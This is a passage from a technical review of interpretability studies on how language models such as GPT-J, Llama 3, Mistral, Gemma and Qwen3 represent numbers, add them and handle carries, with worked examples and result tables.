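| line and four circles | 7.21 | 86% |
| four circles only | 6.83 | 82% |
| nine strongest principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| polynomial of degree 9 | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix does better than the nine directions along which the vectors vary most, so it captures what matters for addition and not just the largest variation. The polynomial also has nine terms but does badly. Removing the helix directions from the operand's vector hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

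Two controls reduce the worry that nine flexible functions could fit anything. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no useful effect, and a helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20 percent. But none of the baselines uses circles with other periods, so the experiment shows that periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 work well, but not that they work better than, say, 4, 20 and 50.

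The helix is also an incomplete description of numbers in general. It performed better than the principal components on subtracting 23, but worse on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Those tasks apparently depend on features of numbers that the helix's four circles and line leave out.

### 47 + 31 as angles

On a circle of period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360 · a/T degrees. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles and dropping full turns.

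| Period | 47 | 31 | Sum of the angles | Result on this circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | remainder 3 |
| 10 | 252° | 36° | 288° | last digit 8 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 111.6° | 280.8° | last two digits 78 |

No step involves a carry. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 100 gives the last two digits without using the last digit as an intermediate result. In exact arithmetic, the circle of period 100 alone would be enough, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn 78 into 77 or 79. The circle of period 2 can help prevent this error because it places neighbouring numbers 180 degrees apart.

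If all four circles have equal weight, the Clock algorithm scores each candidate answer c by the sum of cos(2π(78 − c)/T) over the four periods. The correct answer, 78, gets 4.00. The candidates 68 and 88 get 3.81 each, because they match 78 on three circles and are only 36 degrees away on the fourth. The candidates 77 and 79 get 1.12 each. A model that adds like this should therefore be off by 10 much more often than by 1.

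Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high. A forgotten carry would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They attribute the errors to the final step, in which the model turns the sum's position into an answer token. They also found a general bias towards smaller answers, which would explain why more answers were 10 too low than 10 too high.

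The candidate 178 also scores 4.00, since it has the same position as 78 on every circle. Only the line distinguishes them. The line alone would be a poor way to add, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's numbers (R² = 0.997) and added along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. Small deviations from the line are enough to give the wrong answer.

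### From the operands to the answer in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in GPT-J as four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum, with some help from attention.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn the sum's helix into logits for the answer.

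The evidence for the second step comes from patching heads at the last token. Of GPT-J's 448 heads, 20 accounted for 83.9 percent of the effect of patching all of them. To sort these, the researchers compared a head's total effect on the answer with its direct effect, the part that reaches the logits without passing through later components. They scored each head as a carrier of operands by

(1 − direct effect / total effect) · (effect with only the operands' helices / effect with all three helices).

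If 10 percent of a head's effect is direct, and 95 percent of its effect remains when its output contains only the helices of a and b, its score is 0.9 · 0.95, or about 0.86. The corresponding score for the sum is the direct share times the fraction of the effect that remains when the output contains only the sum's helix.

| Role | Heads | Layers | Attend mainly to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
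| Carry the operands | 11 | 9–14, with two in 16 and 18 | both operands | operand helices, for later MLP layers |
| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | operands and last token | helices of both operands and the sum |
| Output the sum | 5 | 24–26, with one in 19 | last token | the sum's helix, straight to the logits |

Of the 20 heads, 16 had a clear role and four were mixed. When the researchers restricted the 16 to their assigned roles, the 20 heads together kept almost 80 percent of their effect. Only the four mixed heads could help form the sum, so most of that work must take place in the MLP layers.

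Eleven MLP layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) had 95 percent of the effect of all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the sum's helix described the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of their influence went through later layers. From layer 19, the helix described the outputs less well, and more of their influence went directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this change as the shift from forming the sum to writing it out.

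They then modelled the input to individual neurons, before the nonlinearity, with waves in a, b and a + b:

N(a, b) = Σ over t = a, b, a + b of [c_t · t + Σ over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of c_(T,t) · cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T)].

They fitted the constants c and d separately for each of 4,587 neurons, about 1 percent of the total. These neurons were enough for GPT-J to complete 80 percent of the prompts when all the others were set to their average values. Replacing their real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75 percent of that performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mainly on the waves in a and b, and neurons in later layers mainly on the waves in a + b.

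This is strong evidence that GPT-J's middle MLP layers take in periodic representations of the operands and output a periodic representation of the sum. The Clock algorithm is still a hypothesis about how they compute one from the other. It has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this multiplication. The Pizza algorithm, which averages the two positions and then doubles the angle, would also end with the sum on a circle. Neurons whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b don't distinguish the two algorithms either, since McCracken and colleagues found this type in both Clock and Pizza networks.

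### What the three models share

| Finding | GPT-J | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fitted helix can replace the operand's vector | yes | yes | yes |
| The sum's helix can replace the last token's vector | yes | yes | yes, but with less effect |
| Roles of individual heads and MLP layers | examined | not examined | not examined |
| Waves in the inputs of individual neurons | examined | not examined | not examined |

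The sum's helix at the last token is not enough to show that all three models use the Clock algorithm, though Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as compelling evidence. A model that computed 78 in a different way could still end up with a vector that the helix of 78 fits well. In GPT-J, separate evidence on MLP layers 14 to 18 makes it more plausible that the model uses the Clock algorithm, but their study has no such evidence for Pythia or Llama.

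They were surprised that the result was weaker in Llama, because the operands' helix works well there. They suggest, but did not test, that Llama might use additional or modified algorithms because its gated MLP layers have built-in multiplication, which GPT-J and Pythia lack. They also note that the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 have different activation patterns from those they saw in GPT-J. If the gated layers do explain the difference, GPT-J is a poor guide to all three families in this report, since Mistral and Qwen use gated MLP layers too.

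### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly, beginning with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February. It does not move six steps around a circle of months, even though earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle.

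Feucht and colleagues located this calculation with distributed alignment search, the method described earlier for finding causal subspaces. They trained it separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, using at most 16 directions in the residual stream at the last token. Just before the layer 18 MLP, swapping values in these subspaces could change the starting month, day or hour, or the number of steps to add. Just after this MLP, the researchers could swap the result instead, which worked 85 to 98 percent of the time on all four tasks. For plain sums, swapping one operand before the MLP worked only 62 to 64 percent of the time, so the two operands may already be partly combined by then.

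Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make Llama answer February. Inserting the result of a month question into a plain sum made the model output the number in over 60 percent of cases, and never a month. Even for month questions the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the transferred result was the correct sum (30 in this case) in 63 percent of interventions. Llama had added correctly but failed to convert 30 into June.

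This transfer raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 became the top answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for month questions because they never require it. Circles would produce this ambiguity, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

To find the responsible neurons, they measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the subspace for the sum. Only 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 passed a threshold chosen by eye. Setting these 28 to zero lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86 percent. The losses in the second experiment came mostly from sums with two large operands, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. The 28 neurons are essential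 to addition in Llama but far from a complete circuit, since the other layers were intact in both experiments.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron that fires at every tenth sum also writes to the circle of period 10, and the groups write in perpendicular directions. Within a group, the neurons' output vectors, weighted by their activations, add up to a vector that points at the sum's position on the circle. The researchers show this for the problem "four hours after 18:00", where the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each point at the position of 22.

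The group of period 2 has only two neurons. One fires when an even and an odd number are added, and the other fires when two even numbers are added. When Feucht and colleagues switched off these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its direct neighbours. The reason can be seen in the score calculation for 47 + 31, where removing the circle of period 2 shrinks the lead of 78 over 77 from 2.88 to 0.88 but leaves its lead over 68 at 0.19.

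The gated neurons may also supply the multiplication that was missing in GPT-J. For a vector h from the residual stream, a neuron's activation in Llama is

SiLU(g · h) · (u · h),

where g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one factor for each input. For example, the gate of neuron 8887 is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other factor is active when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. At 15:00 plus six hours, both conditions hold. In plain sums, however, both factors of all 28 neurons respond to both operands. So the clean product of two operands appears in calendar and clock questions, but not in the kind of sum this report is about.

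Steering tests give the account further but qualified support. The researchers trained probes to read the circles from plain sums, then used the same directions to try to shift the model's result in all four tasks. On average the answers shifted as intended, but only after the researchers scaled the circles to ten times their natural size, and steering mostly failed for some prompts, such as three months after January. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, acknowledges the problem in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

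Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models have the same mechanism. But in their results, Llama resembles GPT-J more than the weak helix fit for the sum suggested, since both models process operands and sums on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

### Newer models: Gemma 4 and Ministral

In October 2026, *Beyond the Readout* reported that a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, relies much less on such waves. This Google model accepts text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. In the main experiments, the researchers gave it additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture.

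For each of the four combinations, they used distributed alignment search to find a causal subspace of 22 directions in layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. Training kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the directions so that replacing one prompt's values along them with a second prompt's values made the second prompt's answer as probable as possible. In tests on expressions outside the training set, this swap made Gemma write the complete second answer in 69 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the combination. Of the subspace sizes tested, 22 directions was the smallest that kept at least 90 percent of the effect of 32.

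This method doesn't assume any periods, so it tests the circles more fairly than fitting a helix does. The researchers ranked the directions in each subspace by how well they align with Fourier features, then swapped only the top 11. This recovered about 84 percent of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B and about 23 percent in Gemma 4. The other 11 directions in Gemma recovered about 7 percent, so most of the effect required both halves together.

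Part of this gap may come from the different sizes of the subspaces. Llama's has 16 directions, so the top 11 make up over two thirds of it, compared with half of Gemma's. The top directions also align only loosely with the waves, with a mean squared cosine of 13.1 percent in Llama and 2.6 percent in Gemma. But the contrast between the two models seems real, because it also appears in a more direct test that the difference in size doesn't affect. Steering along the waves made the intended number the model's top answer in 52 percent of trials in Llama, but in only about 5 percent in Gemma, which is roughly chance.

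The cause of this difference between Gemma and Llama is unknown. Gemma is newer, larger and instruction-tuned, and it has a different tokenizer. Llama has to produce 78 as a single token, so it needs the exact number at that step, while Gemma only has to produce the 7 first. Mistral and Qwen also write one digit at a time, so Gemma could be a better guide to them than Llama. However, a comparison of two models can't show that the tokenizer is responsible for the difference.

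Gemma calculates the whole answer before it writes the first digit. Of the 22 directions, 9 affect the digit about to be written, and the output layer can't read the other 13 at that step. When the researchers swapped only those 13 between numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, Gemma still wrote the 5, but its top choice for the second digit changed to the other number's second digit in 77.6 percent of cases.

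The paper's other main result concerns text and images within Gemma. When a subspace learned on one kind of input was used on the other for the same operation, it recovered on average 53.2 percent of the effect of a subspace learned on that other kind. Rotating the swapped change raised recovery to 71.8 percent, and both rotating and rescaling it raised recovery to 91.4 percent. Rescaling alone recovered under 1 percent. Gemma evidently arranges numbers in the same way for both kinds of input but along different directions. This result covers only one model, so it does not show whether Llama, Mistral and Qwen agree with one another.

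The researchers repeated much of the analysis in Ministral-3-14B, from Mistral AI. The 32-dimensional subspace there gave them less control, with swaps producing the complete second answer in only 30 to 40 percent of cases. After they removed the 9 directions that affect the current digit, the remaining 23 still encoded numbers in matching ways across text, images, addition and subtraction. Given 20 numbers not used to align the tasks, the aligned vectors identified the right one in 93 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for random subspaces. Swapping the hidden directions also redirected the second digit, but less often than in Gemma.

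*Beyond the Readout* doesn't report the Fourier comparison for Ministral. The replication is therefore evidence that one model from Mistral AI calculates the whole answer early, but it doesn't show whether that model uses circles, as Llama does, or mostly does without them, as Gemma does.

### Heuristics and the Clock

Nikankin and colleagues describe addition in Llama 3 as a bag of heuristics with no robust algorithm behind it, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as the Clock algorithm. These seemingly incompatible accounts partly describe the same neurons.

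Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 5 in one operand, which is 1 at multiples of five, 0.31 at the numbers next to them and −0.81 at the rest. If the neuron fires only when the wave is above 0.5, a researcher looking at its activations will label it "operand is a multiple of five". A wave of period 100 is above 0.5 for about 33 numbers in a row, so a neuron that reads it will look like a range detector. Neuron 9208 in Llama 3 responds to results that are from 240 to 300 or have tens digit 5. The tens digit repeats with period 100, so a wave of that period could explain the second part of this response. The first part is harder to explain with circles alone, because a pure wave of period 100 would have the same values from 140 to 200.

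Several findings support the heuristics account. Nikankin and colleagues could predict which sums the model would do worse on when they removed neurons with a given label. Nobody has isolated the Clock's multiplication in plain sums in GPT-J or Llama. The effect of GPT-J's neurons on the answer tokens is periodic, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that simple trigonometric functions describe it poorly.

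The same few periods appear in the operands, the neurons and the sum, which supports a Clock because a loose collection of patterns would not require this. In Llama 3.1, the neurons of each period together indicate the right position on their circle, although no single neuron determines it. The model also reuses these neurons for months and hours, which suggests a general procedure, since patterns specific to written sums would be of little use there.

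For short periods, the two accounts are best read as descriptions of the same computation. The heuristics describe when each neuron fires, and the circles describe what the neurons produce together. Feucht and colleagues come closest to showing both. They found neurons that follow simple firing rules and whose outputs add up to the correct angle. How the models compute the size of the result is less settled, because the study of the 28 neurons probably missed some with long periods, and because circles don't explain why neurons respond to a single range of numbers.

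Researchers still disagree about how models combine the angles. A model could multiply sines and cosines, as the Clock does, or it could have learned a small table for each circle. In the table for parity, one neuron would handle even plus odd and another even plus even, and the table for remainders after division by 5 would work the same way. Both methods would give the correct position for whole numbers, but an experimenter could tell them apart by moving an operand to a point between two numbers on a circle. With the Clock, the sum would move by the same angle, while a table would tend to hold the sum at one number and then jump to the next.

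This matters for comparing families because two models could have the same circles but combine them differently, as Llama and GPT-J may do. It is still unclear whether Mistral and Qwen have the circles, because Kantamneni and Tegmark did not fit the helix in either, and Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's procedure would need changes for models that split numbers into digits. In "47+31=", Mistral and Qwen read 4 and 7 as separate tokens, so a helix for 47 could form no earlier than the 7 token, after attention has brought in the 4. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such models to need additional algorithms for combining the digits. A fair test would fit a helix for the whole number and a separate circle for each digit, then patch both and compare their effects on every digit of the answer.

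## Digits and carries in models with different tokenizers

Llama 3 and Mistral split numbers into tokens differently, but both encode each digit of a number similarly. Levy and Geva (2025) showed this in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* by fitting a circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models differ more in how they use the digits. At "=", Llama 3 computes all three digits of a sum such as 578, while Mistral computes the first digit and sometimes gets the carry into that digit wrong.

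### The same digits in Llama 3 and Mistral

Levy and Geva gave each model the whole numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and recorded the vector at the number's last token in every layer. For each digit position they trained a circular probe, which multiplies the vector by a matrix with two rows to get a point in the plane. Training brings this point as close as possible to

(cos(2πv/10), sin(2πv/10)),

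where v is the digit. The digit 0 belongs at 0 degrees, 3 at 108 and 7 at 252. To read a digit from a new number, the experimenter takes the angle of its point and divides by 36 degrees. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers, tested them on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. They then did the same for other number bases.

| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
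|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 2,000 (the whole number on one circle) | 0% | 0% |

These are averages over all layers from the third onwards. In the best layer, base 10 reached 96 percent in Llama 3 and 100 percent in Mistral.

Bases 9 and 11 give the fairest comparison with base 10, because numbers up to 2,000 have at most four digits in all three. Base 5 probably does well because it is related to base 10. For example, a number's last decimal digit determines its last digit in base 5. The failure of the single large circle is weak evidence about whether the models encode size, since neighbouring numbers on it are only 0.18 degrees apart.

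A circular probe can succeed even if the model doesn't arrange the digits in a circle. If the ten digits have sufficiently different vectors, some matrix will map them onto any ten points, including points on a circle. This makes the Mistral result less informative, because Mistral splits 1478 into four tokens, and attention heads that only copied the 1, 4 and 7 to the last position would make all four digits readable there. The probe might do fairly well even on a Mistral with random weights, so that would be a useful control.

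The Llama 3 result is more surprising because the model's tokens don't reveal their digits. In separate work, Levy and Geva averaged Llama 3's layer 5 vectors for all numbers with the same tens digit, and the ten averages also formed a circular pattern.

Researchers tested whether Llama 3 uses these circles by shifting one digit by 5, which is half a turn. For example, on the prompt "375 + 0 =", they reversed the vector's components along the two directions of the tens probe in layer 3, which should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15 percent of cases for the hundreds digit, 10 percent for the tens and 15 percent for the units. Its answer was close, for example with the shifted digit off by one, in 47, 50 and 50 percent of cases, respectively. A similar change along a straight line representing the number's size worked less than 1 percent of the time.

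The digit circles affect Llama's output, but they probably aren't its only representation of the number. Levy and Geva had to scale up the reversed components by a factor of 19, and even then most answers weren't exact. The model also only had to repeat a number, not add. Levy and Geva didn't run the shift test on Mistral, so we know only that the digits are readable in that model.

Llama 3's mistakes also suggest that it works with digits. When Levy and Geva asked it to add seven numbers, most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When they asked which of two numbers was larger, it was wrong 6 percent of the time if only the units differed and 8 percent if only the hundreds differed. A model that compared numbers purely by size would make far fewer errors when the hundreds differed.

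### How far ahead the models calculate

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, looked at which digits of the answer are present just before the model starts writing it. They gave Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, which also has one token per digit, sums of two three-digit numbers with three-digit results. They then used a linear probe at the last token to try to read each digit of the result.

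In Llama 3, which writes the answer as one token, the probes recovered all three digits with high accuracy. In Mistral and Gemma, they recovered only the hundreds digit with high accuracy. They partly recovered the tens digit, and their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24 percent in every layer, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

Baeumel and colleagues propose that Mistral and Gemma look only one digit ahead. To write the hundreds digit, the model adds the two hundreds digits and estimates the carry from the tens digits alone. With t as the sum of the tens digits, the carry is either

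⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1)/10⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first value assumes that the units produce no carry, and the second assumes that they do. If the two values differ, the rule picks one at random.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they carry 1 to the hundreds whether or not the units produce a carry. The first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 440. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry 1 only if the units produce a carry. The units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds to 4, giving 402. A model that looks only at the tens has no information about the carry from the units, so half the time it starts its answer with a 3.

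To test the rule, they sorted sums by how carries move through them and tried 100 of each type. The table gives the percentage of correct hundreds digits.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
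| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 86 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units to hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 81 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma fail where the rule is uncertain and almost nowhere else, while Llama 3 has no trouble with the same sums.

The rule predicts where errors occur better than it predicts their number. Mistral and Gemma would get 50 percent of the difficult sums right by guessing randomly, but they get 71 to 86 percent right. Some information about the units must therefore reach the step that writes the hundreds digit. The probes could easily have missed it because they tested for the units digit of the result, while the model needs only the carry from the units. A probe for that carry would be a better test.

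The predicted overall accuracy is also too high. Baeumel and colleagues expect 97.4 percent correct first digits, because the rule yields a guess for only one of the 19 possible sums of two digits. But that sum, 9, is the most common and occurs in 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the rule predicts about 95 percent. Mistral got 94.6 percent right without a solved example in the prompt and 97.5 percent with one, and Gemma got 97.1 and 98.0 percent. Three of these four results are better than the rule predicts.

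Carries are harder to predict when more numbers are added. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, and a carry from the units could raise this to as much as 31, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3. With four operands, a rule that uses only the tens digits leaves the carry uncertain for about 30 percent of sums, which gives an expected accuracy of about 85 percent. Without a solved example, Mistral got 79 percent of the hundreds digits right and Gemma got 83 percent.

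*Beyond the Readout* found that Gemma 4 12B calculates the whole answer before writing the first digit. This is consistent with the limit, because those answers had at most two digits and looking one digit ahead was enough.

To find out whether Llama 3 has a similar limit, Baeumel and colleagues tested it on six-digit numbers, which it reads and writes as two three-digit tokens. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, Llama writes 223 first, and its last digit depends on whether 382 + 634 reaches 1,000. The hundreds digits, 3 and 6, add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the tens do. On such sums, Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. It stayed high when the hundreds digits produced the carry directly, as in 111721 + 111435.

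They conclude that Llama 3 also looks one digit ahead. The test doesn't quite establish this, because it had no sums in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 without a carry. Llama might default to no carry whenever the carry is uncertain. Still, both Llama and Mistral have trouble with a carry that has to pass through a 9 into the token they are writing. This happens in three-digit sums for Mistral but only in longer ones for Llama.

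### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) report in *Modular Arithmetic* that Llama 3 produces each digit of a three-digit answer with a different group of MLP neurons. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but not Mistral or Qwen.

They recorded the activations of MLP neurons at the last token on 1,000 additions without carries. For each digit position, they sorted the sums by their pair of digits. In the units position, 347 + 231 belongs with 217 + 651, because both require 7 + 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score for that position:

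F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of sums with digit pair c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those sums, and μ is the mean activation over all sums. The score is high if the activation differs a lot between digit pairs and little between sums with the same pair. For example, two equally common pairs with mean activations of 1 and 3 and a variance of 1 each give a score of 1.

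A neuron joined a position's group if its score exceeded a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0.4 to 1.0. With 1,000 sums and 55 pairs of digits that add up to 9 or less, a neuron with random activity would score only about 0.06, so chance can't explain such scores. But a high score doesn't show that a neuron adds, because a neuron that responds only to the last digit of the first operand would also score highly. The groups therefore probably mix neurons that represent the operands with neurons that combine them.

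The swap experiment tests whether each group controls its own digit. The researchers ran the model on a sum such as 123 + 456 = 579 and replaced one group's activations with those from 123 + 562 = 685. In Llama 3 8B they did this from layer 15 or 16, where the operands arrive, to layer 24. Swapping the units group should give 575, swapping the tens group 589, and swapping the hundreds group 679. For 200 pairs of sums that share the first operand, the table gives the rise in the intended answer's probability, in percentage points, and the flip rate (how often the model's answer changed to the intended one).

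| Model | Units: rise / flip rate | Tens: rise / flip rate | Hundreds: rise / flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 / 51% | 22.8 / 33% | 45.6 / 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.2 / 24% | 17.7 / 15% | 29.7 / 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27.8 / 44% | 42.6 / 54% | 37.4 / 51.5% |

The swaps are fairly selective. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of each unintended combination of the two sums' digits by about 5 points or less. The units group is less cleanly separated, since swapping it also raised the probability of answers with both the units and tens digits of the other sum by 10.6 points. About 30 points of probability went to answers that weren't any combination of the two sums' digits. In OLMo, swapping the units group raised the probability of answers with only the hundreds digit of the other sum by 11.3 points.

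Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, has a different pattern. Just before it writes the hundreds digit, the hundreds group contains 70 to 90 percent of the neurons in each layer. The tens group is large only in layers 28 to 31, and there is no units group. Probes on the older Gemma 7B also found little trace of the units digit at this step. Swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the other sum's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. This is weak evidence for a specialized group because the swap replaced most of the neurons, and Baeumel and colleagues call the result somewhat trivial.

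### How specific the groups are

In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3 percent of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer (about 8,600 of 14,336) belong to one of the groups, so much of each layer is sensitive to particular digits. But Nikankin and colleagues needed only 200 neurons per layer to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on arithmetic, so the groups are too broad to count as a circuit in the usual sense.

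The neuron groups also depend on the chosen threshold. Baeumel and colleagues tried seven values and reported the best one for each group. They apparently chose it using the same sums that provided the results, which makes the effects look larger than they would on new sums. For the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B, the best threshold was 0.9 when the second operand changed and 0.8 when the first one did, so even this group isn't a fixed set of neurons. The groups have almost no neurons in common at thresholds of 0.7 and above, but the units and tens groups in the table use lower thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5.

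The reported swaps don't include random groups of the same size. The selectivity of the swaps partly makes up for this, because there is no reason to expect a random group to change the units while leaving the hundreds alone.

The main data contain no carries, which is the most serious limitation for a comparison with Mistral. Without carries, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits above it, so the task splits into three independent parts. Any model that solves it could appear to work digit by digit.

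A separate test on Llama 3 8B did include carries. Baeumel and colleagues took 347 + 231 = 578 and swapped in the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. If the group also carried the 1, the answer should be 582, and otherwise 572. Answers without the carry gained the most probability. The same happened with the tens group, where a carry would have given 628 and no carry 528. They conclude that Llama probably handles carries separately.

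That conclusion is plausible, but the selection method favours it. A neuron that fires only when the units produce a carry would not have fired on any of the 1,000 sums used to find the groups, so it could not have been selected for any group. Scoring neurons on sums with carries would show whether the units group really excludes such neurons.

The carry test is also relevant to the Clock account of Llama's addition. If the units group supplies the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and other neurons supply a circle with period 100, then after the swap the short circles indicate a last digit of 2, while the long circle still points at 78. The nearest numbers ending in 2 are 82, which is 4 away, and 72, which is 6 away. The Clock would therefore make 582 slightly more likely than 572, while separate tens neurons would make 572 more likely. Sorting the results by these distances would help distinguish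 the two accounts, but the published averages combine all the sums.

Some neurons in the digit groups resemble the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described. Neuron 136 in layer 19 responds to even results and belongs to the units group, while neuron 2705 in layer 23 responds to results from 900 to 999 and belongs to the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues looked at only the 20 highest-scoring neurons per group and layer and present this result as preliminary. The resemblance suggests that the digit groups are partly another way of sorting the same neurons.

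### Why Qwen3 gets carries wrong

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of carry errors that doesn't rely on a fixed lookahead. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT, which also write one digit at a time. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and focused on the last layer at the step where the model writes the fifth digit. They stopped each answer at its first mistake so earlier errors couldn't affect later digits.

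Their main quantity is the carry potential, Φ, which is the carry before rounding down:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one place to the right, r₂ the sum two places to the right, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, this gives 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. For 123 + 392 + 136, it gives 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The correct carry is 1 in both cases, but 1.02 is so close to 1 that a small error could turn the carry into 0.

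Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives an error rate of about 34 percent for a Φ of 1.02, 2 percent for 1.10, and practically zero for 1.51.

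Qwen3-4B's errors follow this pattern fairly well. They are common when Φ is near a whole number and rare in between, and the formula fits the error rates best with noise σ of about 0.05 (R² = 0.80). Of 705 errors at the fifth digit in one test, 657 were off by one, the error a wrong carry would produce. The fitted noise was also about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B adding twelve-digit numbers, and 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B-IT, although the fit was somewhat looser.

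Another experiment confirms that the carry is the weak point. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the sum of the current column from Qwen3-4B's last layer and another to read Φ, then calculated the digit from both readings. When they replaced the probe's carry with the true one, 96.0 percent of the digits were right. When they used the true column sum instead, 90.5 percent were right. The model usually adds the current column correctly, even when it writes the wrong digit.

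The evidence that Qwen uses a continuous Φ is weaker. The researchers moved last-layer vectors from the cluster for "4 with a carry of 1" towards the cluster for "5 with a carry of 2", and the output changed from 4 to 5. Examples near the boundary needed a smaller shift than examples well inside a cluster. But the model has largely determined the digit by the last layer, so the direction between the clusters also contains the difference between the output tokens 4 and 5. Moving along it would change the answer even if the model had computed the carry in some other way.

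An intervention in earlier layers would be more convincing. Information about the digits becomes readable at layer 24 of 36, and the outputs of the attention heads show the sharpest gains in information about the carry there. The MLP outputs mostly gain it later. If attention brings in the carry, studying only MLP neurons, as *Modular Arithmetic* does, would miss part of the process.

### One-digit lookahead or a noisy estimate

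The noise in Qwen3 could come from a short lookahead. If a model adds the next column exactly and replaces everything further to the right with its average, the ignored digits' contribution to Φ has a standard deviation of about 0.05 for three random numbers. Wen and colleagues found noise of the same size in Qwen3-4B, so its errors on three-number sums may have much the same cause as Mistral's. But the match may be a coincidence. For four and five numbers, the same calculation gives about 0.06, while the fitted noise rises to 0.12 and 0.25, so ignored digits can't be the only source of error.

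The sums 147 + 255 and 141 + 261 can help distinguish these explanations. Both equal 402 and have a Φ of 1.02 at the hundreds digit. In the first, the tens digits add up to 9, so a one-digit lookahead can't determine the carry. In the second, they add up to 10, so a one-digit lookahead is enough to determine it. A model that makes a noisy estimate of Φ should fail equally often on both sums, while a model that looks one digit ahead should fail only on the first.

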